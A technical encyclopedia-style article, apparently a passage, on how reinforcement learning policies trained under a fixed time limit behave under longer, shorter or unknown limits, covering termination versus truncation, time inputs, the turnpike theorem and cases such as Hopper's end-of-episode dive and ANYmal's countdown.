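# Reinforcement learning policies trained under a time limit and used with a longer, shorter or unknown one

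## Time limits in training and in use

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It usually trains in runs that a timer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, gives 1,000 steps as the default in two common physics simulators. After training, the agent may be used with a longer time limit, a shorter one or none. Its behaviour then depends largely on whether the time limit was treated as part of the task during training, and on how much information about time the agent had.

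### Rewards, returns and values

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a numerical *reward* and a new situation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first page of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes the *state*, a complete description of the world at that moment, from an *observation*, which may be incomplete. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state or observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An *episode* is one run of interaction from a starting state to an end.

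Reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Time limits can break this assumption without anyone noticing.

The agent's aim is to collect as much total reward as it can. That total, the *return*, has two standard definitions. One stops at a limit $T$. Counted from step $t$, it is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

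where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. Because this sum has finitely many terms, $\gamma$ may equal 1, which leaves every reward at full weight. The other definition has no last term:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ normally has to be below 1, or the sum may grow without bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 100, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

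The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. It is finite in the first formula and infinite in the second. OpenAI points out that researchers often mix the two, setting up an algorithm to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards but using a discount factor to estimate how good a state is.

That last quantity is the *value* of a state, the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. Nearly all learning algorithms estimate it, because it lets them evaluate an action long before the final return is known. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so an algorithm can improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next. This is called *bootstrapping*.

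With a finite horizon, a state's value depends on how many steps remain. Suppose a simulated robot earns one point for each step it stays upright and never falls. Its undiscounted value is 500 with 500 steps left and 10 with 10 left, even if its joints are in the same position. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 100 at every step.

### Deadlines that belong to the task, and deadlines that belong to training

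*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit and describes the consequences of confusing them. Some tasks really do end after $T$ steps. Nothing afterwards matters, so the agent should maximise the return up to $T$. In other tasks, the limit exists only to make training more convenient. In the paper's example, a simulated ball pushes a cube to a target, the target jumps to a new place, and the pushing starts again, with no natural end. Training episodes stopped after 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and the agent was then tested over 1,000 steps.

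Cutting such a task short gives the agent more varied experience. An agent left to run may wander in circles or spend its whole training in one part of the environment, whereas frequent resets to different starting states expose it to many situations. Resets also make it easier to process episodes in batches. Some tasks fall between these two types. An agent in a maze has no fixed deadline, but its episode ends when it finds the exit. A training limit there only stops attempts that are making no progress.

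An episode ends in *termination* when the task itself ends, such as when the robot falls or the agent reaches the goal. It ends in *truncation* when something outside the task stops it, such as a time limit that exists only in training. No further reward can come after a termination, so the value of whatever follows is zero. A truncated run would have earned more reward if it had continued, so the algorithm should add its estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing rewards. Pardo and colleagues call this correction partial-episode bootstrapping.

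*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent should optimise for exactly that many laps, even if its line through the last corner would put it into the wall just after the finish. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it is slightly slower over the laps that count but stays on the track.

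Gymnasium is the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which was for years the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. After each step, Gym returned a single flag, "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The reason for the reset, whether the episode had terminated or been truncated (for example, by a time limit), was in a separate dictionary that many programmers never checked. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, the developers searched Google for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 (DQN is a widely used value-learning algorithm) and found that only one of the top four results handled the two cases correctly.

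Version 0.26 of Gym therefore replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers had considered backward-compatible designs but rejected them because old code would have kept running while silently ignoring truncation. Google's TensorFlow Agents library, whose tutorial was the only one that had passed the test, follows another convention. Its *tf_agents.trajectories.TimeStep* gives every step a label (first, middle or last) and a discount. A last step is a termination if its discount is zero, which removes all future value, and a truncation if its discount is positive.

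*rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU routines for working out which actions deserve credit for a reward, uses a value of zero after a termination and a separately supplied value after a truncation. According to its documentation, the second value has to come from elsewhere because training data are stored in one long buffer, where the entry right after a truncated episode belongs to the start of the next one.

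The designer of a task still has to decide whether its time limit is a termination or a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a deadline inherent in the task as a termination, and requires the agent's observation to include the time remaining in that case. Gymnasium's built-in time limit, which it applies to environments by default, reports a truncation, so a designer whose task does end at $T$ has to signal termination in the environment's own code.

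### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues show why the remaining time matters with a small example called the Last Moment problem, which has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can "stay" for a reward of 0 or "jump" to B for a reward of +1. B has no exit, and every step spent there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after $T$ steps.

With no discounting, a jump with $n$ steps remaining after it earns $1 - n$ in total. If $T$ is 10, an agent that jumps on the first step earns −8, one that never jumps earns 0, and one that stays for nine steps and jumps on the tenth earns +1. The best plan for a known $T$ is therefore to stay for $T - 1$ steps and then jump.

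An agent can follow that plan only if it can tell the tenth step from the third, and state A looks the same on both. In the true description of the problem, "A with one step left" and "A with eight steps left" are different states, so an agent that sees only "A" is missing part of the state that determines what it should do. Pardo and colleagues conclude that for any $T$ above 1 such an agent can do no better than stay put. This is right for a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. With $T = 2$, however, a policy that jumps with probability one half at each step earns a quarter of a point on average. For $T$ of 3 or more, randomness does not help.

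### What a policy can know about time

A *clockless policy* has no information about time, so in a given state it chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. Without that information, the ending of an episode at the time limit appears random. Pardo and colleagues note that the apparent probability of an episode ending in a particular state depends on the agent's behavior. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of $T$ steps, that state seems to end the episode with probability $1/T$, but if it always leaves at once, the state seems never to end the episode.

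An *elapsed-time clock* gives the policy the number of steps that have passed. Gym and Gymnasium have an optional add-on that appends the current step to each observation. A *remaining-time clock* gives the number of steps left. Pardo and colleagues gave their agents this clock as a single number scaled between −1 and 1. When every episode has the same limit $T$, the two clocks carry the same information, because the steps left are $T$ minus the steps passed. The researchers chose the remaining time because it also works when limits vary. At step 50, an elapsed-time clock reads 50 whether the episode lasts 60 steps or 1,000.

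A policy whose network has memory can learn to keep time even when the clock is left out of its input. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for measuring a gap of 10 to 100 frames between two flashes on a screen, then waiting equally long before looking at a target. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did this almost perfectly, even for gaps it had not trained on. Its memory cells worked like a counter, with activity that rose during the gap and fell during the wait.

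The same researchers also trained an agent with no memory, which learned the task more slowly and less exactly. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen, so the position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. A policy can thus use its own movements to track time, and ordinary tasks offer similar clues. For a robot that runs forward from a fixed start, the distance covered is a fair guide to the step count.

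Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, removed even those clues. Their agent watched a video and earned a reward for marking every fourth frame. Activity in its memory network settled into oscillations with a period of four steps, and the network still kept time when the researchers replaced the video with a blank one.

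Both experiments rewarded the agent for keeping time, and only over short spans of at most 100 frames in one and a few steps in the other. They are weak evidence that a network with memory will learn to count to 1,000 in a task where counting doesn't increase its reward. The case is different when a jump just before the deadline increases reward, because counting then helps the agent time the jump.

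### When the limit changes

The *deployment horizon* is the horizon that applies when the policy is in use. It may be longer than the trained limit $T$, as for a robot that trained in 1,000-step episodes and must walk all afternoon. It may be shorter, as when a delivery that allowed 200 steps in training must be finished in 100. It may also be unknown, as when a run ends because a battery dies or an operator steps in, and some jobs have no end. Language-model agents, in which a language model chooses each step of a task, face the same changes when the cap on their steps or output length differs from the one in training.

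When the time limit changes, the old policy may no longer be the best one. Whether it is still the best depends only on the task and its rewards, and for a small problem one can work this out on paper. In the Last Moment problem, the best plan for ten steps is to stay nine times and then jump. With any other number of steps, the jump comes at the wrong time, even if the agent follows the plan perfectly.

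Usually only a test can show whether the trained network behaves sensibly under the new limit. Training fitted the network to the inputs that came up, which were states the agent could reach within $T$ steps of a starting point and, if it had a clock, readings between 0 and $T$. If a robot learned to walk with $T = 1{,}000$, it should walk the same way at step 1,001 as at step 999, but a network with an elapsed-time clock now receives a number it has never processed. A shorter limit brings few unfamiliar states but may require the agent to hurry in ways it never practised. With no limit, a remaining-time clock has no correct reading, so whoever runs the policy has to choose a number to give the network.

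## When a change of horizon should make no difference

In many tasks, such as walking, the time limit matters only near the end. The turnpike theorem gives conditions under which this must be true of the best possible policy.

### A corridor with two exits

An agent stands in a corridor and must move one cell left or right at every step. An exit one step to the left gives a reward of 20, and an exit four steps to the right gives 50. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching an exit ends the task. The total reward is 19 for going left and 46 for going right, so the agent should go right whether it has no time limit, ten steps remaining or ten thousand. It should go left only when three or fewer steps remain, because it could not reach the exit on the right in time.

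Suppose that training cuts every episode off after $T = 3$ steps and always starts the agent in the same cell. Going left earns 19 and walking right until the cut earns −3, so the agent learns to go left. Under any longer limit, the policy still goes left and earns 27 points less than it could. Partial-episode bootstrapping would not reliably fix this, because no training episode reaches the exit worth 50 and the agent has no experience of that reward to estimate from. Bootstrapping would reliably fix it if some episodes started further to the right.

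A policy that learned the best behaviour for $T = 4$ goes right, which is also the best choice under every longer limit. The *turnpike integer* of this corridor is four, the smallest number of remaining steps at or above which the best action is also best with no time limit. The count includes the step the agent is about to take.

The definition needs the word "always" because the best action for a short horizon may agree with the unlimited one and then stop agreeing as the horizon grows, as Feinberg and He (2025) note in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*. For example, suppose both exits were one cell further away and the first cell to the right held a coin worth 1. The agent should then go right for the coin with one step left, left with two to four steps left, and right again with five or more.

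### The turnpike theorem

*The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) traces the name "turnpike" to the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, who studied the best way for an economy to grow between a given start and a given end. If the period is long enough, the best path moves close to one ideal level, stays there most of the time and leaves only near the end, as a driver joins a motorway, or turnpike, and leaves it near the destination. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (Shapiro, 1968) proved a version for the kind of decision problems used in reinforcement learning.

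Shapiro's theorem covers problems with finitely many states, finitely many actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Each such problem has a number $N$ such that, with $N$ or more steps left, every action that is best under the time limit is also best with no limit. The proof below is essentially the one in Piunovskiy's *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021), which credits the theorem to Shapiro.

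Let $W_n(s)$ be the highest expected discounted return from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and $W_\infty(s)$ the highest with no limit. With no steps left, $W_0(s)$ is whatever the task pays for ending in $s$, usually nothing. The value of taking action $a$ with $n$ steps left, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

$$Q_n(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{n-1}(s')$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$. The best action is the one with the highest $Q_n$, and that highest number is $W_n(s)$. Replacing $W_{n-1}$ with $W_\infty$ gives $Q_\infty(s,a)$, the value of the action with no limit.

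The first step of the proof is to show that the limited values approach the unlimited ones. The formula multiplies next-state values by $\gamma$, so each extra step multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$. After $n$ steps, $W_n$ and $Q_n$ each differ from their unlimited counterparts by at most $\gamma^n \lVert W_0 - W_\infty \rVert$, where $\lVert W_0 - W_\infty \rVert$ is the largest difference between $W_0$ and $W_\infty$ in any state.

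Next comes the gap between good and bad actions. In each state, take the actions that are not best with no limit and measure how far each falls short of $W_\infty(s)$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest shortfall anywhere in the problem. Since there are finitely many states and actions, $\Delta$ is greater than zero. (If every action is best in every state, there is nothing to prove.)

Now choose $n$ large enough that $\gamma^n \lVert W_0 - W_\infty \rVert$ is below $\Delta/2$, and take any action $a$ that is not best with no limit. Then

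$$Q_n(s,a) < Q_\infty(s,a) + \frac{\Delta}{2} \le W_\infty(s) - \frac{\Delta}{2} < W_n(s).$$

The outer inequalities hold because the limited and unlimited values differ by less than $\Delta/2$, and the middle one holds because $a$ falls short by at least $\Delta$. So the value of $a$ is below $W_n(s)$, the value of the best action, and $a$ cannot be best with $n$ steps left. The same holds for every larger $n$, which completes the proof.

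The theorem does not determine the best action in the last $N - 1$ steps, where it may change from step to step and may depend on the reward at the deadline. The Last Moment problem, in which the agent should jump only at the final step, has a turnpike integer of 2 for any discount factor between one half and 1.

### How many steps are enough

The proof also gives a sufficient number of steps. Solving its condition for $n$ yields

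$$n > \frac{\ln\left(2\lVert W_0 - W_\infty \rVert / \Delta\right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and there is no extra reward at the deadline, then $W_0$ is zero and $W_\infty$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 50.3, so 51 steps are enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\Delta$, it gives 756.3, so 757 steps are enough.

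| Discount factor | Steps for $\Delta = 0.1$ | Steps for $\Delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 757 | 986 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 | 12,200 |

The discount factor affects the bound much more than the gap does. Making the gap ten times smaller adds about 22 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 229 at $\gamma = 0.99$, whereas moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by more than ten. With a training limit of 1,000 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees that an optimal policy would act as if there were no limit for the first 244 steps of each episode. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it guarantees this for none of them.

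The true turnpike integer can be far smaller than the formula's value. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$, going right from the starting cell is worth about 44.6 and going left 19, so the turnpike integer is still 4, whereas the formula gives about 350. The formula covers the worst arrangement of rewards with the same discount factor, gap and range of values, and the corridor is far from that worst case.

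The formula can therefore show that a training limit is long enough, but not that it is too short. Using it also requires knowing $\Delta$, which usually means having already solved the problem. The number of states and actions cannot be used in place of $\Delta$. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, constructed a simple example in which the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy can grow arbitrarily quickly with the size of the problem.

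### Near-ties and the discount factor

The turnpike integer can become very large when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other leads to a room that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, including the step through the door. With no time limit, the room is worth $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 when $\gamma$ is above 0.9.

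At $\gamma = 0.99$ the room is the better choice with 11 or more steps left. This minimum rises to 25 steps at 0.91, 45 at 0.901 and 66 at 0.9001. It grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 0.9 from above, because the room's advantage shrinks towards zero and the agent has to collect almost all of the endless stream of rewards before the room becomes the better choice.

Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, showed that nearly all finite problems have discount factors around which the turnpike integer grows without bound. They warn practitioners against choosing a planning horizon from a single estimate of the discount factor. Feinberg and He are more hopeful, concluding that a small change in the discount factor may speed up a calculation that converges slowly. In the door problem, raising the discount factor from 0.901 to 0.91 reduces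 the number of steps required from 45 to 25.

At exactly $\gamma = 0.9$, both doors are worth 1 with no limit, so a policy that chooses the room is optimal. Under a finite limit of $n$ steps, however, the room is worth only $1 - 0.9^n$. The theorem still holds, since taking the 1 is best under every finite limit and also best with none. But an action that ties for best with no limit need not be best under any finite limit. Piunovskiy therefore describes the theorem as useful when each state has a single best action. The loss from choosing the room is small, about 0.005 with a limit of 50 steps.

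With a discount factor below 0.9, the agent should take the reward of 1 whatever the time limit, so the turnpike integer is 1 and a change of horizon makes no difference to the best action. Yet over 100 steps the room would give a total reward of 10. The theorem concerns discounted return, but a person who uses the policy may care about the undiscounted total. The best policy for the training objective can then stay the same under a longer limit and still be the wrong one for that person's purpose.

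### Without discounting

With $\gamma = 1$ the proof fails at its first stage, because extra steps no longer shrink the error. The values may not converge as the horizon grows, as with the robot that earns a point for every step it stays upright.

Piunovskiy proved an undiscounted version under an extra condition. The best total reward for $n + 1$ steps differs from the best total for $n$ by an amount that may depend on the starting state. The condition is that this amount becomes the same for all starting states as $n$ grows. Then, with enough steps left, every optimal decision belongs to a policy with the highest possible average reward per step. The condition holds, for example, if there is some state that the agent might be in after a fixed number of steps, wherever it started and whatever it did.

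A high average reward is a weaker guarantee than a high total reward. In the corridor, every policy that reaches an exit and stops has a long-run average reward of zero, so this version of the theorem does not distinguish the exit worth 50 from the one worth 20.

The extra condition can also fail, as in Piunovskiy's example of a random walk down the whole numbers, which one can read as a worker using up hours. The worker may start a job whenever zero or more hours are left, and receives full pay even if the job overruns. Job A takes 2 hours and pays 2. Job B takes 2 hours or, with probability $\varepsilon$, 3 hours, and pays $h$, which is between 2 and $2 + \varepsilon$. Job A pays more per hour on average, so one might expect the worker to prefer it whenever the deadline is far away.

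The best choice depends on whether the number of hours left is odd or even, however many there are. Job A is the only best choice for any even number from 2 upwards, and job B is the only best choice for any odd number. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $h = 2.25$, a worker who has 100 hours and keeps choosing A reaches exactly zero hours left with 100 points and can still start one last job, for a total of 102.25. A worker who has 101 hours and does the same reaches 1 hour left with 100 points and also finishes with 102.25, so the extra hour adds nothing to the total. Choosing B gives the second worker a chance of using up the odd hour along the way, which raises the expected total to about 102.75.

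Only half a point is at stake here, however long the working time, but no clockless policy can collect all of it. The cause is a cycle, because job A always uses two hours and so an odd number of hours stays odd. Schweitzer and Federgruen's *The asymptotic behavior of undiscounted value iteration in Markov decision problems* gives the exact conditions under which the best $n$-step total, minus $n$ times the best average reward, settles to a fixed number for every starting state. It also characterises the cycles that the best policies may contain.

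Discounting removes the difficulty in principle, because the original theorem then applies. But if the discount factor is close to 1, the turnpike integer may be larger than any time limit that matters in practice.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

All of these results describe optimal policies, and a trained network is at best close to optimal. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is sure to pick a best one only if its estimates are off by less than $\Delta/2$. Training does not guarantee errors that small in states the agent never visited. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions. A robot that can apply any torque within a range has actions arbitrarily close to the best one, so $\Delta$ may be zero, in which case the proof fails.

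Networks trained under different limits can also behave alike for reasons unrelated to the turnpike theorem. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) reports such a case in a simulated bricklayer's career of 49 one-year steps, from age 16 to 65. Heavy work earns the most reward but does the most damage to the worker's knees. Knee cartilage wears faster once it has worn past a threshold.

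In this experiment the researchers fixed how the worker divided time among seven activities, and the agent learned only how much effort to put in. They trained agents with horizons of 13, 20, 30 and 49 one-year steps, using ten random seeds for each, and tested all of them on the full 49 steps. At every training horizon, six to eight of the ten agents learned the same behaviour: maximum effort at the start, then a steady decline. With these agents, the worker's remaining cartilage at age 65, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.523 for all four horizons, with a spread of 0.001.

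The shared behaviour was far from optimal. In an exact calculation for the 49-year career, the best policy keeps effort low from the beginning and leaves 0.79 of the cartilage. The discounted turnpike theorem could not explain the agreement in any case, because the researchers trained with $\gamma = 1$.

Maass and Janzen attribute it to the first few updates of the network. They used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that appears to raise the return. At the start of a career the knees are undamaged, so extra effort brings an immediate reward and no penalty yet. In the 49-step runs, all eight agents that followed the common pattern reached maximum effort for the opening year within the first 10,000 training steps, about 1% of training. If the policy settles that early, episode length has little chance to influence it.

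Their mathematical support for this account is limited. In a simplified problem with only two levels of effort, they proved that the first update points on average towards high effort if the immediate gain exceeds an upper bound on the later cost. That bound grows with the horizon, so with the bricklayer's numbers the proof only covers horizons of up to 10 steps, and every horizon in the experiment was longer.

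To test whether the first updates decide the outcome, the researchers changed the network's starting point so that its initial effort was near the optimal level. If the first updates are decisive, many more agents should then avoid the common pattern. Four of ten did, compared with two of ten before. This result was inconclusive, because the researchers had written down in advance that six or more would confirm their explanation and three or fewer would refute it.

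Maass and Janzen also repeated the experiment with a simulated basketball career of 20 seasons, built on the same simulation engine. Agents trained with horizons of 7, 10 and 20 seasons ended with almost the same amount of cartilage, 0.614 or 0.615, but those trained with 15 ended with 0.648. Maass and Janzen connect this exception to the limit of their proof, which is at most about 14 seasons for this career. That explanation does not fit well, because the agents trained with 20 seasons are further past the limit and still match those trained with 7 and 10.

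## End-of-episode behaviour at the wrong moment

Under the turnpike theorem, the best action in the last few steps of an episode can differ from the best action earlier on. A good policy for a fixed limit may therefore include a final move, such as the jump in the Last Moment problem, that is worthwhile only because nothing after it counts. To make that move on time, the policy needs a signal that the end is near. If every training episode has the same limit $T$, many signals work equally well, such as a clock, a count kept in memory or the distance a robot has covered. Under a different limit, most of these signals no longer coincide with the end, so the policy makes the final move too early or not at all.

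### An elapsed-time clock

Suppose an agent with an elapsed-time clock has learned the best plan for the Last Moment problem with $T = 10$, which is to jump on the tenth step. In a 20-step episode it does the same, then spends ten steps in B at −1 each, for a total of −9. Each further step added to the limit lowers the total by another point. In a 5-step episode the clock never reaches 10, so the agent never jumps and scores 0, one point below the best possible score.

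With no time limit, the agent gains 1 on the tenth step and loses 1 on every step after that. At a discount factor of 0.99, its return from the start is about −89.5, whereas staying in A forever would give 0.

The policy is optimal for ten steps, so the mistake is not a failure of training. Unfamiliar inputs did not cause it either, since every clock reading up to the jump also occurred in training. The reading 10 matters only because, in training, it always meant that one step was left.

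### A remaining-time clock

With a remaining-time clock, the same training instead teaches the agent to stay while the clock reads 10 down to 2 and jump when it reads 1. The reading includes the step the agent is about to take, so 1 marks the last step. In a 5-step episode, the clock starts at 5, and the agent jumps on the last step and scores +1. In a 20-step episode, the clock starts at 20, and the readings from 20 to 11 are new to the network. If the agent stays at those readings, the clock reaches 10, and the agent continues as in training and again scores +1.

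Without a deadline, the agent's behaviour depends on the countdown reading that the operator supplies. If the reading is frozen at 1, the agent jumps at once and loses a point per step forever. If it is frozen at 10, the agent waits forever and scores 0, the best possible result. Restarting the countdown every ten steps fails in the same way as an elapsed-time clock, because the reading reaches 1 on the tenth step.

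A scaling error can also mislead the agent about how much time is left. Suppose the policy is trained with a limit of ten steps and its input is the fraction of the episode that remains, so the input is 0.2 on the second-to-last step and 0.1 on the last. The operator then uses the policy with a limit of 1,000 steps and divides the remaining steps by 1,000. The input falls to 0.1 when 100 steps are left, so the agent jumps then at the latest and scores −98 or worse. The fraction is correct, but in training 0.1 meant that one step was left.

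An agent without a clock that has learned to stay put scores 0 under every limit. When there is a deadline, this is one point less than it could have scored, and the shortfall is never larger.

| Policy trained with $T = 10$ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed-time clock | 0 | +1 | −9 | −1 per step after the jump |
| Remaining-time clock, correct | +1 | +1 | +1 if it stays at readings above 10 | No correct reading |
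| Remaining-time clock, frozen at 1 | −3 | −8 | −18 | −1 per step after the jump |
| Remaining-time clock, frozen at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clockless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

### The Hopper's photo finish

Pardo and colleagues found a final move of this kind in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays up. An episode ends early if the robot's body drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers set the limit at 300 steps and trained the robot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, with and without a remaining-time clock.

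With the clock, the robot hopped along efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit, which the researchers called a "photo finish". The dive gains some extra distance but makes the robot lose its balance. With a hundred steps left, diving would reduce the total reward, because the fall would end the episode and forfeit the reward for the remaining steps, but at the very end there is no later reward to lose.

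Pardo and colleagues infer from the way the policy finishes that the dive would lead to a fall, and so to termination, if the simulation continued. They report no measurements from a longer run. Such a policy is therefore useless for a robot that has to keep moving, unless the operator keeps the clock input from reaching the values that trigger the dive.

The robot without a clock did not learn the dive. It acts the same way in the same posture at step 50 and at step 299, so it cannot save the dive for the end, and diving at step 50 would lose the reward from later steps. However, its training became highly unstable when the discount factor was large, and at $\gamma = 1$ it sometimes learned to stay in one place and collect the bonus for not falling.

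### A countdown on a real robot

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a policy to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy received a target position and the time left to reach it, whereas most walking controllers receive a speed to maintain. It also received measurements of its joints, its motion and the terrain. They trained it in simulation in six-second episodes, with targets between one and five metres away.

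The reward for reaching the target came only in the last $T_r$ seconds of each episode:

$$r = \frac{1}{T_r} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x^* \rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is the robot's position and $x^*$ the target. Until then the policy was free to choose its route and pace, subject to small penalties for things like high motor torques and collisions.

With this design, if $T_r$ was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target just before the end. The simulation reset before the robot could crash, but the real robot has no resets and would have crashed. The researchers set $T_r$ to one second, which forced the robot to arrive early enough to stop and stand stably.

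The other behaviour was stalling, in which the robot waited until late in the episode and then ran at the target. The discount factor caused this. Walking incurs a penalty at every step, and discounting makes later penalties smaller, while the reward arrives at the end of the episode no matter when the robot sets out. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a walk with a penalty of 1 per step for 50 steps has a total discounted penalty of 39.5 if the robot leaves at once and 5.3 if it leaves 200 steps later. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

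On the real robot, an operator could command the policy either with target positions, as in training, or with a joystick. The joystick's direction set the direction of the target, and its deflection scaled the remaining time given to the policy. Under joystick control, this time input set the robot's speed instead of counting down to a deadline. The robot walked slowly and carefully when the input was large and hurried when it was smaller.

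The researchers had tested the same idea in simulation by keeping the target three metres ahead and the time reading constant. The policy walked 100 metres, although it had never trained on this task. At one metre per second, that takes 100 seconds, nearly 17 times as long as a training episode.

The clock is frozen here as in the Last Moment problem, but freezing it did no harm. The one-second reward window had probably removed the most dangerous final move before the robot left the simulator, and the robot stays in the approach phase because its target keeps receding. The result supports freezing the clock at a moderate reading if the policy's final move is safe. It would be rash to expect the same of the Hopper with its clock frozen at a few steps.

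### HumanoidBench and the planner's short look-ahead

In the following case, a humanoid robot's loss of balance soon after the end of an episode probably had a different cause from a photo finish, although the two look similar. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, introduced 27 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, including standing still and walking at one metre per second. Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, criticised the benchmark's short episodes, which they gave as two seconds for these two tasks, and argued that they produce policies that do not keep the robot balanced at the end.

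Their evidence came from the walking task, where they ran two controllers six times each. The first followed the benchmark's own reward and scored well for the first two seconds, but its median reward fell almost to zero when the researchers let the simulation run on. The second, with a reward they had modified, kept the maximum score throughout.

However, neither controller could have learned a final move from the two-second limit, because both used model predictive control, which involves no training. At every step, a planner simulates the near future, chooses the actions with the lowest total cost over a short window, carries out the first one and then plans again. For walking and standing, the window was 0.35 seconds. This calculation does not include the end of the episode, so the planner would have acted the same way during the first two seconds of an hour-long episode.

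The planning window is a more likely cause. A planner whose objective covers only the next 0.35 seconds behaves like an agent that is always told it has 0.35 seconds left, so it ignores any fall that happens later. Even a body in free fall drops only about 0.6 metres in that time, and a toppling robot drops less, so the planner can accept a lean from which the robot will not recover.

The window cannot be the whole explanation either, because Meser and colleagues list a single window for each task and the planner with the modified reward stayed upright. The terms they added to the reward penalise early signs of trouble, such as a centre of mass no longer above the feet, a lowered head or an unusual posture. These signs appear within 0.35 seconds even when the fall itself does not. The most likely cause is therefore a short window combined with a reward that reacts too late. A run with the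 original reward and a longer window would help separate the two, but Meser and colleagues report none.

Stopping episodes at two seconds did affect the scores, because it hid the loss of balance. In a third task, pushing a box to a target, the simulation stopped as soon as the box arrived, and the planner drove the robot into postures it could not recover from. Meser and colleagues recommend longer episodes and repeated tasks with changing goals, which is sensible whatever caused the falls.

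The two-second figure is doubtful. According to Sferrazza and colleagues, the walking and standing tasks end after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls, and the controller acts 50 times per second, so a full episode lasts 20 seconds. The physics simulator advances in steps of 0.002 seconds, and 1,000 of those make two seconds, so Meser and colleagues may have counted simulator steps instead of control steps. If so, the learning agents in the original benchmark trained on episodes ten times longer than Meser and colleagues assumed. For these two tasks, the agents also received only joint positions and velocities, with no clock to trigger a final move.

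### A count kept in memory

A policy can also track time in its own memory, as the recurrent network of Deverett and colleagues did. The count normally starts when the memory is cleared at the beginning of an episode, so it measures elapsed time and fails in the same way. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that counts to ten in memory scores −9 in a 20-step episode, the same as an agent that receives the count as an input.

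One difference is that the count isn't in the list of inputs, so a designer who has deliberately left out a clock may not notice that the policy has one. Another is that an operator can't set the count directly. Clearing the memory restarts it, and doing so every nine steps would prevent the jump altogether, but it would also erase everything else the memory held.

A network without recurrence can have a weaker version of this clock if its input is a stack of recent observations. When the stack starts blank and fills one observation at a time, the number of blanks shows which step the episode has reached, until the stack is full. Pardo and colleagues say that stacks and recurrent networks may partly make up for a missing clock. This substitute is useful if the deadline is part of the task, but harmful if it was only used in training. Language-model agents may wrap up early for a similar reason,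 because their input includes a growing record of their own work.

### Observations that track time

Other inputs, such as the distance covered, can also trigger a final move. Suppose a robot always starts at the same place, covers 0.1 metres per step and trains with a limit of 300 steps. A dive at the 30-metre mark is then as good as a dive at step 300, so training favours neither rule.

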